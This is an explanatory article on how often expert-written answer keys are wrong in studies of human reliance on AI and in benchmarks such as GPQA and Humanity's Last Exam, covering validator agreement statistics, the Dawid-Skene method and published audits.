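# How reliable are expert-written answer keys in studies of reliance on AI?

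## What a hidden-truth study asks of its answer key

Researchers who study trust in artificial intelligence want to know, among other things, whether people can tell a good AI answer from a bad one. They give someone a question, show them an AI system's answer, and record what the person does with it. In a hidden-truth study, participants have no way to check the AI's answer. The researchers believe they know which answers are correct because they have an answer key that participants never see. The key lists the answer that counts as correct for each question and is usually written by experts in the subject. Every result, from accuracy to the measures of reliance on the AI, comes from comparing participants' choices with the key.

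Many papers call the key the "ground truth". MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives two senses of the term. In general, it means information known to be true from objective evidence. In AI work, it means the data that developers treat as the "correct" answer and measure accuracy against, and these data are not guaranteed to be true. "Keyed answer" is a more modest term for whatever answer the key contains, right or wrong.

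### Why the questions lie beyond the participants

The practice of asking people about things they don't know comes largely from scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Watching people catch an AI's mistake when they already know the answer teaches little about how they would do with a system more capable than they are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) focuses on cases where people must assess matters outside their expertise, because checking becomes hard there. Participants judged claims about little-known developments such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. Their accuracy, measured as agreement with the statements the research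 team had marked as true, rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

A common design for such work is "sandwiching", which *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes as testing oversight methods with a model that outperforms unassisted humans but not experts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the test as whether non-experts with a model's help can approximate expert judgment. The design therefore uses the experts' answers as the standard and assumes that the experts know better than the model.

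There is also a more practical reason to choose questions that participants can't easily answer themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants who went beyond a single turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia's team suspects that part of the original gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy produces good scores without anyone evaluating an AI answer, and it stops helping once the AI knows everything the person knows. For their own experiment, they therefore chose contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Unaided participants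 got 55% right on two-option questions, where guessing gives 50%.

In a hidden-truth study, no participant is in a position to object to the answer key. People would object to an error on an easy question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included attention checks such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and if the key had said two, someone would probably have complained. The study's main questions were thirty two-option puzzles, mostly on physics and probability, which the team designed so that people would often get them wrong. In a trial run with 90 students, accuracy on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%. A score of 19% on a two-option question can mean that the question misleads people's intuition, as the team intended, and nothing suggests that their key is wrong. But a wrongly keyed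 question that 81% of the students answered correctly would also have scored 19%.

How people respond to the AI's answers doesn't reveal the errors either. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed four questions with an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. On a fifth question, those who had received no feedback still went along with the assistant 48% of the time, compared with 38% for people whose assistant had always been right, a difference that was not statistically significant. During the first four conversations, the no-feedback groups did accept true answers more often than false ones (81% against 48%), so their choices carry some information about the truth. But with only one decision per question, that information is too weak to correct a key.

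### One trial, step by step

Most of these studies use the same kind of trial. It descends from older research on human advice, the judge-advisor framework, in which, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recount, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and must decide what to do with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI and found that 20 of them had people answer, then see the advice, then revise. (Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people or crowd workers as participants.)

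Suppose a participant picks B on a question with four options, sees that the AI chose C, and changes to C. The researchers later check the answer key, which lists C as correct. Raees and Papangelis describe the usual coding, which marks the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer, in that order, as 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. This trial is coded 0, 1, 1 because the participant was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the participant took its advice.

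If the expert who wrote the question had marked B as correct instead, the same clicks would be coded 1, 0, 0. A participant who may have taken good advice would then be recorded as having abandoned a right answer because of the AI.

Researchers also use the key to sort the AI's answers into right and wrong before participants arrive. In one item reproduced in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which uses problems in the style of competitive entrance exams, the AI's answer and the "gold" answer are both A, so the AI counts as correct. Recchia and colleagues gave each participant four questions, of which the model had answered three correctly and one incorrectly. An error in the key could change that ratio.

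In a conversation, the advice a person receives may differ from the model's stored answer. Recchia's team looked at 72 conversations after which participants had answered correctly although the stored answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had produced arguments for the correct answer. Some studies also show participants the keyed answer after each trial, as Jones and colleagues did in their feedback conditions. A wrong key in such a study would distort participants' behaviour as well as the scoring, because they would learn from it.

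The two measures that matter most are over-reliance, the share of wrong AI answers that participants accept, and under-reliance, the share of correct AI answers that they reject. Someone who accepts every answer has complete over-reliance and no under-reliance. Both measure behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is an action, so someone who says they deeply distrust the AI but accepts its wrong answer has over-relied.

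Some researchers define reliance more narrowly, because a person who already agreed with the AI may not have been influenced by it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) leaves reliance undefined when the human and the AI recommend the same thing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for people who start with the right answer and switch to the AI's wrong one. Two other measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, use the same restriction. Whichever definition they choose, researchers need to know which answers are right. Ibrahim and colleagues object that the usual metrics "presume binary correctness and a known ground truth", which open-ended AI output rarely offers. Keys also fail on four-option questions, which are meant to have one right option and three wrong ones.

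### How a key fails

Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six sets of physics questions that developers use to test AI systems (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026). The faulty items they published show most of the ways an answer key can go wrong.

The simplest flaw is a wrong answer. One question, from the expert-written collection Humanity's Last Exam, asks for the ratio of two quantities that both have the form 1 − cos θ. The right answer is 2 − √2, about 0.59, but the keyed answer was −√2 because the writer did the algebra correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake in the last line. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be negative either, and anyone who remembers school trigonometry could have rejected the keyed answer immediately if they had seen it.

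Other questions have ambiguous wording. An undergraduate problem describes a particle that a restoring force pulls back to its resting point against resistance, and asks whether it could ever return there faster if the resistance were below a certain critical value. The keyed answer was no, which is reasonable if "return" means coming to rest without overshooting. The AI under test answered yes, which is correct if "return" means reaching the point at all, even while swinging past it.

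A problem may also be missing an assumption needed for the answer, even when every sentence is clear. One research-level problem asks for the lowest energy of a magnet model and gives the coupling strengths as 1, but doesn't specify whether they multiply Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half the size. Physicists commonly use both conventions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

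Some questions have several defensible answers. Two good housing lawyers who have read the whole file may disagree about which of four arguments gives a tenant the best chance of fighting an eviction. The answer key will contain the choice of whichever lawyer wrote the question.

A key can also go out of date. A key written in 2020 that names China as the world's most populous country was correct then, but the United Nations estimates that India overtook China in 2023.

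All of these differ from a grading error, in which the program or person comparing an answer with the key misreads a correct answer. In one of the problems that Ansari and colleagues examined, the task is to find the tension in a rope around three balls, given the weight P of each ball. The AI answered P/(3√6) and the keyed answer was √6·P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the AI's answer by √6 shows that the two are equal, but the automatic grader scored expressions by their form and awarded zero. In that question set, graders had made this sort of mistake on 40 of the 56 questions that went to review. Correcting the key would not fix these mistakes. Studies with four options mostly avoid the problem because they compare letters, though it can still occur if a program has to work out from a paragraph of AI prose which letter the AI meant.

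The categories are also less clear-cut in practice. Two reviewers independently examined 196 of the rejected answers in the physics audit and disagreed about what had gone wrong in 56 of them. In 34 of those disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question or its key and the other blamed the grader.

The most important distinction for scoring is between a wrong key and a contested question. A key is wrong if the question has a right answer and the writer missed it, while a question is contested if competent experts still disagree after seeing each other's reasons. Two physicists shown the −√2 calculation would quickly agree, but the two housing lawyers might respect each other's memos and still disagree. Disputes over ambiguous wording or a missing assumption usually end once someone fixes the text, since each reading then has its own right answer.

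Changing the keyed answer corrects the error when the key is wrong, but when experts disagree about the answer, it only changes which participants lose the mark. Either way, the score on a contested question measures which expert participants happen to agree with. A tie-break can hide whether a key was wrong or the question was contested. In the physics audit, a third review settled all 56 disagreements, which gave every item a label but didn't show whether the first two reviewers would have come to agree.

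### An invented study with a known fault

The consequences are easiest to see in a hypothetical study whose faults are known in advance. It has 1,000 four-option questions (the format of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions), with one participant's decision on each. Participants answer, see the AI's answer, and answer again, without feedback. The key is wrong on 100 questions because the writer missed the right answer, which is among the other three options. For now, none of the questions is contested. The figure of 100 keeps the arithmetic simple. A real team would not know how many of the key's answers were wrong, or which ones.

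That team would want to know the highest score anyone can get. A participant who truly got every question right would still lose marks on the 100, so a reader who assumes the maximum is 100% will misjudge everyone. The team would also want to know whether people follow the AI too much. This is hard to judge because some of the AI answers that count as wrong under the key are right, and it is sensible to accept them.

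A hidden-truth study also needs a way to determine who is right when the AI and the answer key differ. Sandwiching assumes the experts are right. That assumption has become harder to make. For four of the six physics sets, Ansari and colleagues sent reviewers 250 questions on which graders had rejected the answers of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. The reviewers attributed 12 of the rejections to mistakes by the model. However, the review covered only rejected answers on those sets, so the count leaves out any question where the model and the key made the same mistake.

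## Estimating how often the key is wrong from expert disagreement

A research team can estimate how often its key is wrong by asking other experts, called validators, to answer questions they didn't write, without seeing the key. When a validator chooses a different answer from the key, the question is faulty or at least one of the two experts has made a mistake, and the team has to work out which.

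The team has the validator choose an option and write down the reasons before revealing the keyed answer and the writer's explanation. This order matters because an expert who reads the explanation first is likely to follow its steps instead of solving the problem. When the answers differ, the validator either admits a mistake or objects to the question. Someone on the team then reads the comments and records each mismatch as a validator mistake or a question flaw. If the validator and the writer still disagree after the validator has seen the explanation, the question may be contested and need a different kind of scoring.

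Deciding which mismatches are errors in the key takes judgement. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests language models on UK public health guidance, notes that reviewers can disagree about how much context a multiple-choice question needs, such as the population or period, and about when a tempting wrong option becomes as good as the keyed answer. Pairs of experts therefore reviewed 150 questions, and all the reviewers together settled the discrepancies. The team reported its error rate with a Wilson 95% interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a percentage estimated from a sample. If such a review found 15 faulty questions in 150, the interval would run from about 6% to 16%.

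### What GPQA's validators found

David Rein and his colleagues measured expert disagreement on a larger scale for GPQA. They paid experts in biology, physics and chemistry to write questions and answer each other's. On the unfiltered set of questions, the answering experts agreed with the key 65% of the time. Taken alone, that means the key could be wrong on up to 35% of the questions.

The team then read every validator's response and found that in a quarter of the mismatches, the validator had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Discounting those cases, which made up about 9 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement, raised agreement to 74%. Rein therefore estimates that up to 26% of the questions contain mistakes.

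That figure is a maximum for the key error rate, the share of questions whose keyed answer is wrong. The actual rate should be lower, for two reasons. Some validators will have been wrong without realising or admitting it, since even experts in the same subfield don't all know the same things. Rein also counts ambiguous or badly phrased questions as mistakes, and some of those have a correct keyed answer.

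Most AI developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. A question was included if both expert validators chose the keyed answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. A question can meet this standard and still be unsound, because a validator can choose the keyed answer for a bad reason. Rein therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. He suspects the share is near the top of that range, but calls this an intuition with no measurement behind it. The only way he can think of to measure it is for writers and validators to talk through each question together.

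GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein estimates that each question took roughly two hours of work: 30 minutes to write it, 15 minutes for each of two expert validators, and 20 minutes for each of three skilled non-experts. The non-experts were included to show that outsiders couldn't find the answers. But they spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, partly because the team offered large bonuses for correct answers.

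Having two experts validate the invented study's 1,000 questions at GPQA's pace would take 500 hours and cost around $50,000. Recruiting them could be harder than covering the cost, because most people with the deepest expertise have good jobs and don't need the extra income.

### Why 26% disagreement isn't a 26% error rate

A little arithmetic shows how far apart disagreement and the key error rate can be. Suppose the writer and the validator are each right with probability r, and that one expert's errors are independent of the other's. They agree whenever both are right, which has probability r². They also agree when both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. If errors fall at random on the three wrong options, that happens in a third of the cases where both are wrong. So:

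agreement = r² + (1 − r)²/3

If A is the rate at which experts agree and r is the share of questions each expert gets right, then r = (1 + √(12A − 3))/4. Agreement of 74% means that each expert is right about 86% of the time, so the key is wrong on about 14% of the questions. If agreement is 65%, the key is wrong on about 20%.

With 74% agreement on 1,000 questions, the model predicts the following:

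| Writer's keyed answer | Validator's answer | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 733 |
| right | wrong | 123 |
| wrong | right | 123 |
| wrong | wrong, on a different option | 14 |
| wrong | wrong, on the same option | 7 |

The key is wrong on 144 questions, while the experts disagree on 260. In nearly half of the disagreements, the key is right and the validator is wrong. The experts also agree on seven questions where the key is wrong.

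GPQA's raw agreement figure of 65% fits the formula better than its 74% figure. The formula assumes two independent answers, but the 74% counts some validators as agreeing because they changed their minds after reading the writer's explanation. Writers got no similar credit for admitting mistakes. The 65% implies that the key was right and the validator wrong on about 161 of every 1,000 questions, and validators admitted about 88 mistakes per 1,000. It seems believable that they recognised only some of their mistakes, since a careless slip is easier to recognise than a gap in one's knowledge.

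The 65% that experts are often said to score on GPQA is their rate of agreement with a fallible key. Under the equal-accuracy model, those experts were right about 80% of the time.

The assumption that writers and validators are equally accurate is doubtful too. Writers choose a topic they know well and spend twice as long on the question. If the writer is right with probability w and the validator with probability v, the formula becomes:

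agreement = wv + (1 − w)(1 − v)/3

The observed percentage of agreement isn't enough to determine both the key's accuracy and the validators' accuracy, so each row below gives a possible accuracy for the key and the validator accuracy that would produce that percentage.

| Key is right on | Validators are right on, if agreement is 74% | Validators are right on, if agreement is 65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
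| 100% | 74.0% | 65.0% |
| 95% | 77.5% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| 85% | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| 80% | 91.8% | 79.5% |

The invented study's key is right on 90% of its questions. If its validators are right 81.5% of the time, the team will observe 74% agreement, the same as GPQA's adjusted figure. But the team couldn't tell from that percentage alone that the 90% row is the correct one. They would also see 74% agreement if the key were perfect and the validators were right 74% of the time, or if the validators were perfect and the key was 74% correct.

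### What a third answer adds

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, because doctors often have to judge a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, reviewed the methods and counted the unknowns. When two doctors each give a yes or no, there are five things to estimate: how often each misses the disease, how often each sees it where there is none, and how common it is. The data give only three independent numbers. With three doctors, there are seven unknowns and seven numbers. Unless researchers add assumptions, they need at least three doctors, however many categories the doctors choose from.

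For an answer key, two validators plus the writer make three. The calculation is short if each expert has a single accuracy and makes errors that fall evenly on the wrong options. Start by rescaling each pair's agreement so that 0 means the level of chance (25% on four options) and 1 means perfect agreement:

S = (4A − 1)/3

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, lists this as Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S. Now rescale each expert's accuracy in the same way, as u = (4r − 1)/3. If errors are independent, the S of any pair is the product of the two experts' u. Three experts make three pairs, which is enough to solve for everyone's accuracy. For the writer:

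u(writer) = √( S(writer, validator 1) × S(writer, validator 2) / S(validator 1, validator 2) )

In the invented study, each validator agrees with the key on 74% of the questions, and the validators agree with each other on 68%. The three values of S are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.57, so u is about 0.87 for the writer and the key is about 90% correct. If all three experts were equally accurate, every pair would agree equally often. The validators agree with the writer more than with each other, so the writer must be more accurate than they are. With 1,000 questions, chance variation would leave the estimated key error rate between about 8% and 12%.

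Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave the general method, which works for any number of experts and lets each one have a characteristic pattern of errors. Five anaesthetists had rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and as Walter and Irwig recount, one of them had rated every patient three times. Nobody knew the correct ratings. The method handles this by guessing the truth, using the guess to grade the experts, and using the grades to improve the guess:

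1. Make a provisional estimate of the right answer to each question, for instance from the majority.
2. Work out how often each expert gives each answer when the provisional truth is A, B and so on.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question, giving more weight to the experts who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

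The procedure is called expectation-maximisation, or EM. Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure" way to reach the estimates. A later paper, *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), notes that at the time nobody had worked out when it converges or when the data determine a unique answer.

Unlike the simple formula for u, the third step produces a probability for each individual question. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) multiplies how common each candidate answer is by the probability that each expert would have responded as they did if that answer were correct. The results are then scaled to add up to 1.

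Suppose the writer marked B as correct and both validators chose C. Each validator is right with probability 0.815, and so picks a particular wrong option with probability 0.185/3, or about 0.062. The writer is right with probability 0.9, and so picks a particular wrong option with probability 0.1/3, or about 0.033. If all four options are equally likely to be correct before anyone answers, the weight for B is 0.9 × 0.062 × 0.062, or 0.0034, and the weight for C is 0.033 × 0.815 × 0.815, or 0.022. After scaling the weights for all four options to sum to 1, C has an 86% probability of being correct and B has 13%.

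In the invented study, there would be about 77 questions on which the validators agree with each other but not with the key. The key would be wrong on about 67 of these, which is two thirds of all the wrong keys in the study, and 77 questions are few enough for experts to check by hand.

For a multiple-choice key, estimating one accuracy per expert is usually better than using Dawid and Skene's full model. The anaesthetists' categories meant the same thing for every patient, so it made sense to ask whether one anaesthetist tended to rate too generously, but option B has no constant meaning across 1,000 questions. The full model also needs 12 numbers per expert when there are four categories, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that it often overfits small datasets.

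No single pair of validators will have the expertise, or the patience, to answer all 1,000 questions. Most studies would have many people answering a few dozen each, which is too few to estimate any one person's accuracy well. A team can instead treat "the writer", "the first validator" and "the second validator" as three experts and estimate an average accuracy for each role. The team should then give everyone the same version of each question. GPQA's question writers could revise a question after the first validator's feedback, so the two validators didn't always answer the same version.

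### Keeping only the questions that validators endorse

A team can discard every question on which a validator disagreed with the key, instead of estimating the error rate. If the writer and two validators are each right 86% of the time and their errors are independent, fewer than one in a thousand of the remaining keys is wrong. All three are right with probability 0.86³, or 64%. A wrong key remains only if the writer is wrong and both validators pick the same wrong option, which has probability 0.14 × (0.14/3)², or 0.03%.

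GPQA Diamond's rule is a little looser than this. A question could qualify if one validator chose the keyed answer and the other chose a different answer but had clearly made a mistake. A validator who concedes after reading the explanation is not giving an independent opinion, so it is safer to count only one endorsement. Under the same assumptions, a key with one endorsement is wrong about 0.9% of the time. Even if all 198 Diamond questions had qualified this way, independent errors would leave fewer than two wrong keys on average.

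This also removes many good questions. In the invented study, the team would keep about 600 of the 1,000 questions and lose some 300 sound ones along with the 100 bad ones. The sound questions lost would mostly be hard, since those are the ones validators mostly get wrong. A study of how people handle AI answers they can't check would then have easier questions than its designers intended.

The arithmetic also makes the bottom of Rein's range for Diamond look very pessimistic. If only 74% of its questions were sound, the same share as in the unfiltered set, then two rounds of validation removed bad questions at no higher a rate than good ones. But if experts' mistakes are independent, validation removes nearly all the questions with wrong keys and only a minority of those with right ones, so a serious problem in Diamond would have to come from mistakes that experts share.

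### Mistakes that experts share

Experts can share mistakes in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, they go wrong on different questions, but those who get a given question wrong tend to choose the same option. This is common in multiple-choice tests because good writers include a wrong option that looks right. It raises the matching rate, the chance that a wrong answer coincides with a wrong keyed answer, above one third. Filtering still works quite well. Even if wrong answers always coincided, two validators who are each right 86% of the time would let through only about four wrong keys in a thousand.

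Dependence in the stronger sense is more harmful. Nearly everyone trained in a field gets some questions wrong, perhaps because a popular textbook contains the error. Suppose that 20 of the invented study's 100 wrong keys are of this kind, so that the writer and both validators all choose the same wrong option. Filtering by agreement removes practically all of the other 80 but none of the 20. Because it also removes about 300 good questions, the 20 rise from 2% of the original set to about 3% of what remains. If all the errors had been independent, wrong keys would have made up under 0.1% of the remaining questions.

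The agreement figures don't reveal the shared mistakes. Agreement between the key and a validator would be 76%, compared with 74% if all the errors were independent, so shared mistakes make the key look slightly better. The three-expert calculation would put the key error rate at 8% instead of 10%, because it misses the 20 questions on which everyone made the same mistake.

Dawid and Skene's method fails here for the same reason. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) formally states the method's key assumption that, once the true answer is fixed, one expert's response gives no further information about another's. Under that assumption, widespread agreement can only result from widespread accuracy. If validators have all learned the same wrong thing, adding more of them only makes the model assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

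In an example from Walter and Irwig, three experienced readers looked at chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and noted whether the lining of the lungs had thickened. The statistical model estimated that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the true cases. The second reader may have been the weakest, but Walter and Irwig point out that the results would also fit if the other two had made the same mistakes. Those two would then have agreed with each other more often, which would have made the second reader look worse. The same doubt applies to the writer in the invented study, who came out as the best of the three because of a pattern of agreement.

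They expect most correlated errors to be of this kind, since clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients. They conclude that the estimated error rates will then be too low. Similarly, James points out that a homogeneous group of expert annotators can agree closely while amplifying the biases its members share. Validators from the writer's own research group are therefore a poor choice, however well qualified. The reviewers in *Healthy LLMs?* were all full-time employees of one organisation, which is convenient for settling discrepancies but gives less protection against mistakes they would all make.

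Statistical tests can detect some kinds of dependence. When four or more observers give yes-or-no ratings, there is more data than the model needs, so researchers can test whether the pattern of answers fits the assumption of independence. Walter and Irwig caution that the test may miss dependence and that a bad fit can have other causes.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes another option, a model called GLAD. It estimates both each question's difficulty and each expert's ability, so it allows for several experts struggling with the same hard question. But neither approach can catch a mistake that every expert makes. If all the experts choose C, the data look the same whether C is right or wrong, and GLAD will rate the question as easy either way.

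Rein discusses a GPQA question that shows how experts can endorse a faulty item. The question is about Kraus operators, the matrices that describe a process that adds noise to a quantum state. It is wrongly worded as if a state had Kraus operators, when only processes have them. Rein also mentions an error in one of the coefficients. Yet the first validator accepted the keyed answer, blamed a careless mistake of their own, and explained how to find the answer by eliminating options that broke certain mathematical conditions. The second validator pointed out the bad phrasing, but by then the only round of revision was over. After GPQA's release, a physicist told Rein that the keyed option was recognisably the right one despite the errors.

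The flaws did not make this key wrong, but they show that experts can work out what a writer must have meant and answer accordingly. This leads them to the right answer when the flaw is a slip of wording, but to a wrong keyed answer when the writer relied on a common misconception, and their agreement then makes the key look sound. The case also raises a question about the adjustment from 65% to 74%, which counts the key as correct whenever a validator accepts that the mistake was their own, since a validator did so here on a question with two errors in it.

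AI models' scores now provide some outside evidence about how often the Diamond key is wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matches the key on 96.3% of the questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, updated on 1 September 2026, lists models from three companies at about 95%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. If the key were wrong on 26% of the questions, or about 51, GPT-6 Astra would have to give the same wrong answer as the key on at least 44 of them. Wrong answers chosen at random would match the key on only about 17.

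So it's unlikely that anything like 26% of the Diamond key's answers are wrong, unless the models have learned the key's mistakes, which they may have. GPQA's questions and answers are public, so they can end up in training data, and models also learn from the textbooks and papers that the experts read. If a model matches a wrong key for either reason, its agreement is no more independent evidence that the key is right than agreement from a validator in the writer's own department.

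Finding a mistake that writers and validators share requires something other than asking for one more answer. A validator can solve the problem without seeing the options, or use a different method. Rein suggests having writers and validators discuss each question, which would also reveal when they had picked the same option for different reasons.

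## Auditing and repairing an answer key

When a validator's answer conflicts with the key, someone still has to decide which is right and what to do about the question. In an audit, experts examine the conflicting answers and the reasons behind them to determine whether the fault lies with the key, the question's wording, the grading or the AI. Since July 2025, several groups have audited well-known collections of expert-written questions and reported fault rates from about 15% to 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences in which questions they examined and what they counted as a fault.

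### The order of work

Ideally, a team audits every question. If that isn't feasible, it should audit a random sample and estimate the key error rate from that sample alone. It can also audit questions that look suspicious, such as those a validator objected to, but these will have more key errors than the rest, so adding them to the sample would inflate the estimate.

The next step is to find auditors who know each question's subfield, since being a physicist is usually not enough. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, PhD students chose an area of expertise, were asked for 30 reviews each, and could skip up to 15 questions outside that area. Two of the six question sets, CMT-Benchmark (50 questions on condensed matter theory) and CritPt (70 research-level challenges), were harder to staff. Specialists took problems in their own subfields, and the team left 14 of the CritPt challenges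 unaudited because it ran short of suitable people, which is better than assigning them to physicists without the right expertise.

Auditors should then see the competing answers in random order, without knowing which is the key and which came from a validator or an AI. Someone who knows that an answer came from the professor who wrote the question, or from a famous AI model, may prefer it for reasons unrelated to the problem. The physics audit did only part of this. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the team asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. On the other four sets, reviewers received the keyed answer, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, which could sway reviewers who hadn't yet formed their own view of whether the model was right.

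Auditors need to judge separately whether the key is right and whether the AI is right. Ansari's team gave each case a single label, and a fault in the question or key took precedence. If the key and the model were both wrong, the team recorded only a benchmark error. Its count of model errors therefore covers only sound questions, and the model may also have been wrong on some of the faulty ones.

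*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam using finer categories. Reviewers judged the problem statement, the final answer and the worked solution separately, using 19 types of fault in total. Separate judgements are useful because a correct answer can have a bad worked solution, and only the answer affects scores.

After classifying a fault, the team repairs the question or drops it. If only the key is wrong, the team can correct it and score everyone again, but people who answered a question before it was reworded haven't answered the new version. One CMT-Benchmark question about a model of magnetism listed four statements and asked which were true. The key gave (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol answered (a) and (b). The auditor found that the text didn't specify the number of dimensions and that (c) named the wrong quantity for what its writer seemed to mean.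 After both were repaired, the right answer was (a), (b) and (c), which the model then gave. Its earlier answer can't be re-marked against the new key, because statement (c) had changed. In a study with human participants, the team would have to put the repaired question to new people or leave it out.

A repair can also change what a question is about. Zhai and colleagues describe a repaired question on speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a "draft" model propose text that the "target" model accepts or rejects. The question was how often proposals would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two jobs use slightly different computing routines and rounding makes the results differ. The auditors changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct for the algorithm in theory, but the original writer had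 a point about rounding on real machines. The problem looks at least as much like an ambiguous question as a wrong key, and a safer repair would state in the question that it is about the idealised algorithm.

Some questions will remain unresolved, and the record should show why. A question that no one qualified has reviewed is a staffing problem, while one that two qualified reviewers still disagree about may be contested. Zhai's team kept its unresolved items in a separate set, each with a label for the source of the uncertainty and a note of the expertise needed to settle it.

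### Humanity's Last Exam

The public part of Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Each contributor supplied an answer and a detailed explanation, and reviewers with graduate degrees assessed the submissions. However, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, which is barely enough time to understand a question that typically requires graduate-level expertise.

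FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) had answers that conflicted with published evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis to reach this figure.

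The exam's developers then ran their own peer review on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions based on FutureHouse's proposal, and found that experts disputed about 18%. They used several reviewers and let the question writers reply. Phan and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. That is close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range, so the rule for counting objections could explain 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two results.

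The developers audited a sample of 300 questions from the whole public set, removed or revised questions with the kinds of problem they had found, and audited a fresh sample of 300. The second audit found a disagreement rate of 15.4%, with a range of roughly 12% to 20% from sampling error alone. The 18% and 25% figures do not apply to the whole exam.

Phan and colleagues also argue that outsiders can misjudge some of the questions. Certain answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm from the literature. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible available option, which need not be a perfect answer. The point about plausible options seems fair, and auditors should know which questions work that way. Relying on unpublished experiments is harder to accept in a hidden-truth study, because if only the question's writer can confirm the answer, researchers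 are marking participants wrong on one person's word.

Zhai's team at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. First, outside experts judged each problem and answer, AI models attempted the question eight times, and internal experts weighed the results. A question passed only if both the problem and the answer looked sound and nobody saw a serious ambiguity. This left 668 verified questions. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and internal experts settled on the final versions, producing 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain.

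Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, so not all of them corrected a wrong key. The team's test results allow a rough estimate of how many questions had a change to the problem or the answer. If scores stay the same on unchanged questions, a model's overall gain is its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the total. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on the changed text-only questions and 9.95 points on the full text-only set, which implies that about 26% of those questions had changed. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

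Even the 26% figure includes repairs to wording and notation. In computer science, 95% of the faults in problem statements concerned formatting or notation. But most faults in the answers were plain mistakes, with the share ranging from around 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

The uncertain group also includes questions that aren't contested. The repair stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where the team thought it could establish correctness reliably. Among the engineering and humanities problem statements that hadn't passed the first stage, reviewers marked roughly 70% or more as uncertain. Many of those questions may have good answers that the team couldn't confirm.

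### Physics and mathematics

The Yale-led physics audit found a higher rate of faults in its part of the same exam. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions. The grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to faults in the question or key, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model.

The 86 faulty questions are 43% of the 202, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the 104 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer. The audit's labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers examined 84 of the 98 questions, and on 13 of those one blamed the benchmark while the other blamed the model. Only 8 model errors remained after the third review, so at least 5 of the 13 disputed questions must have been judged not to be model errors.

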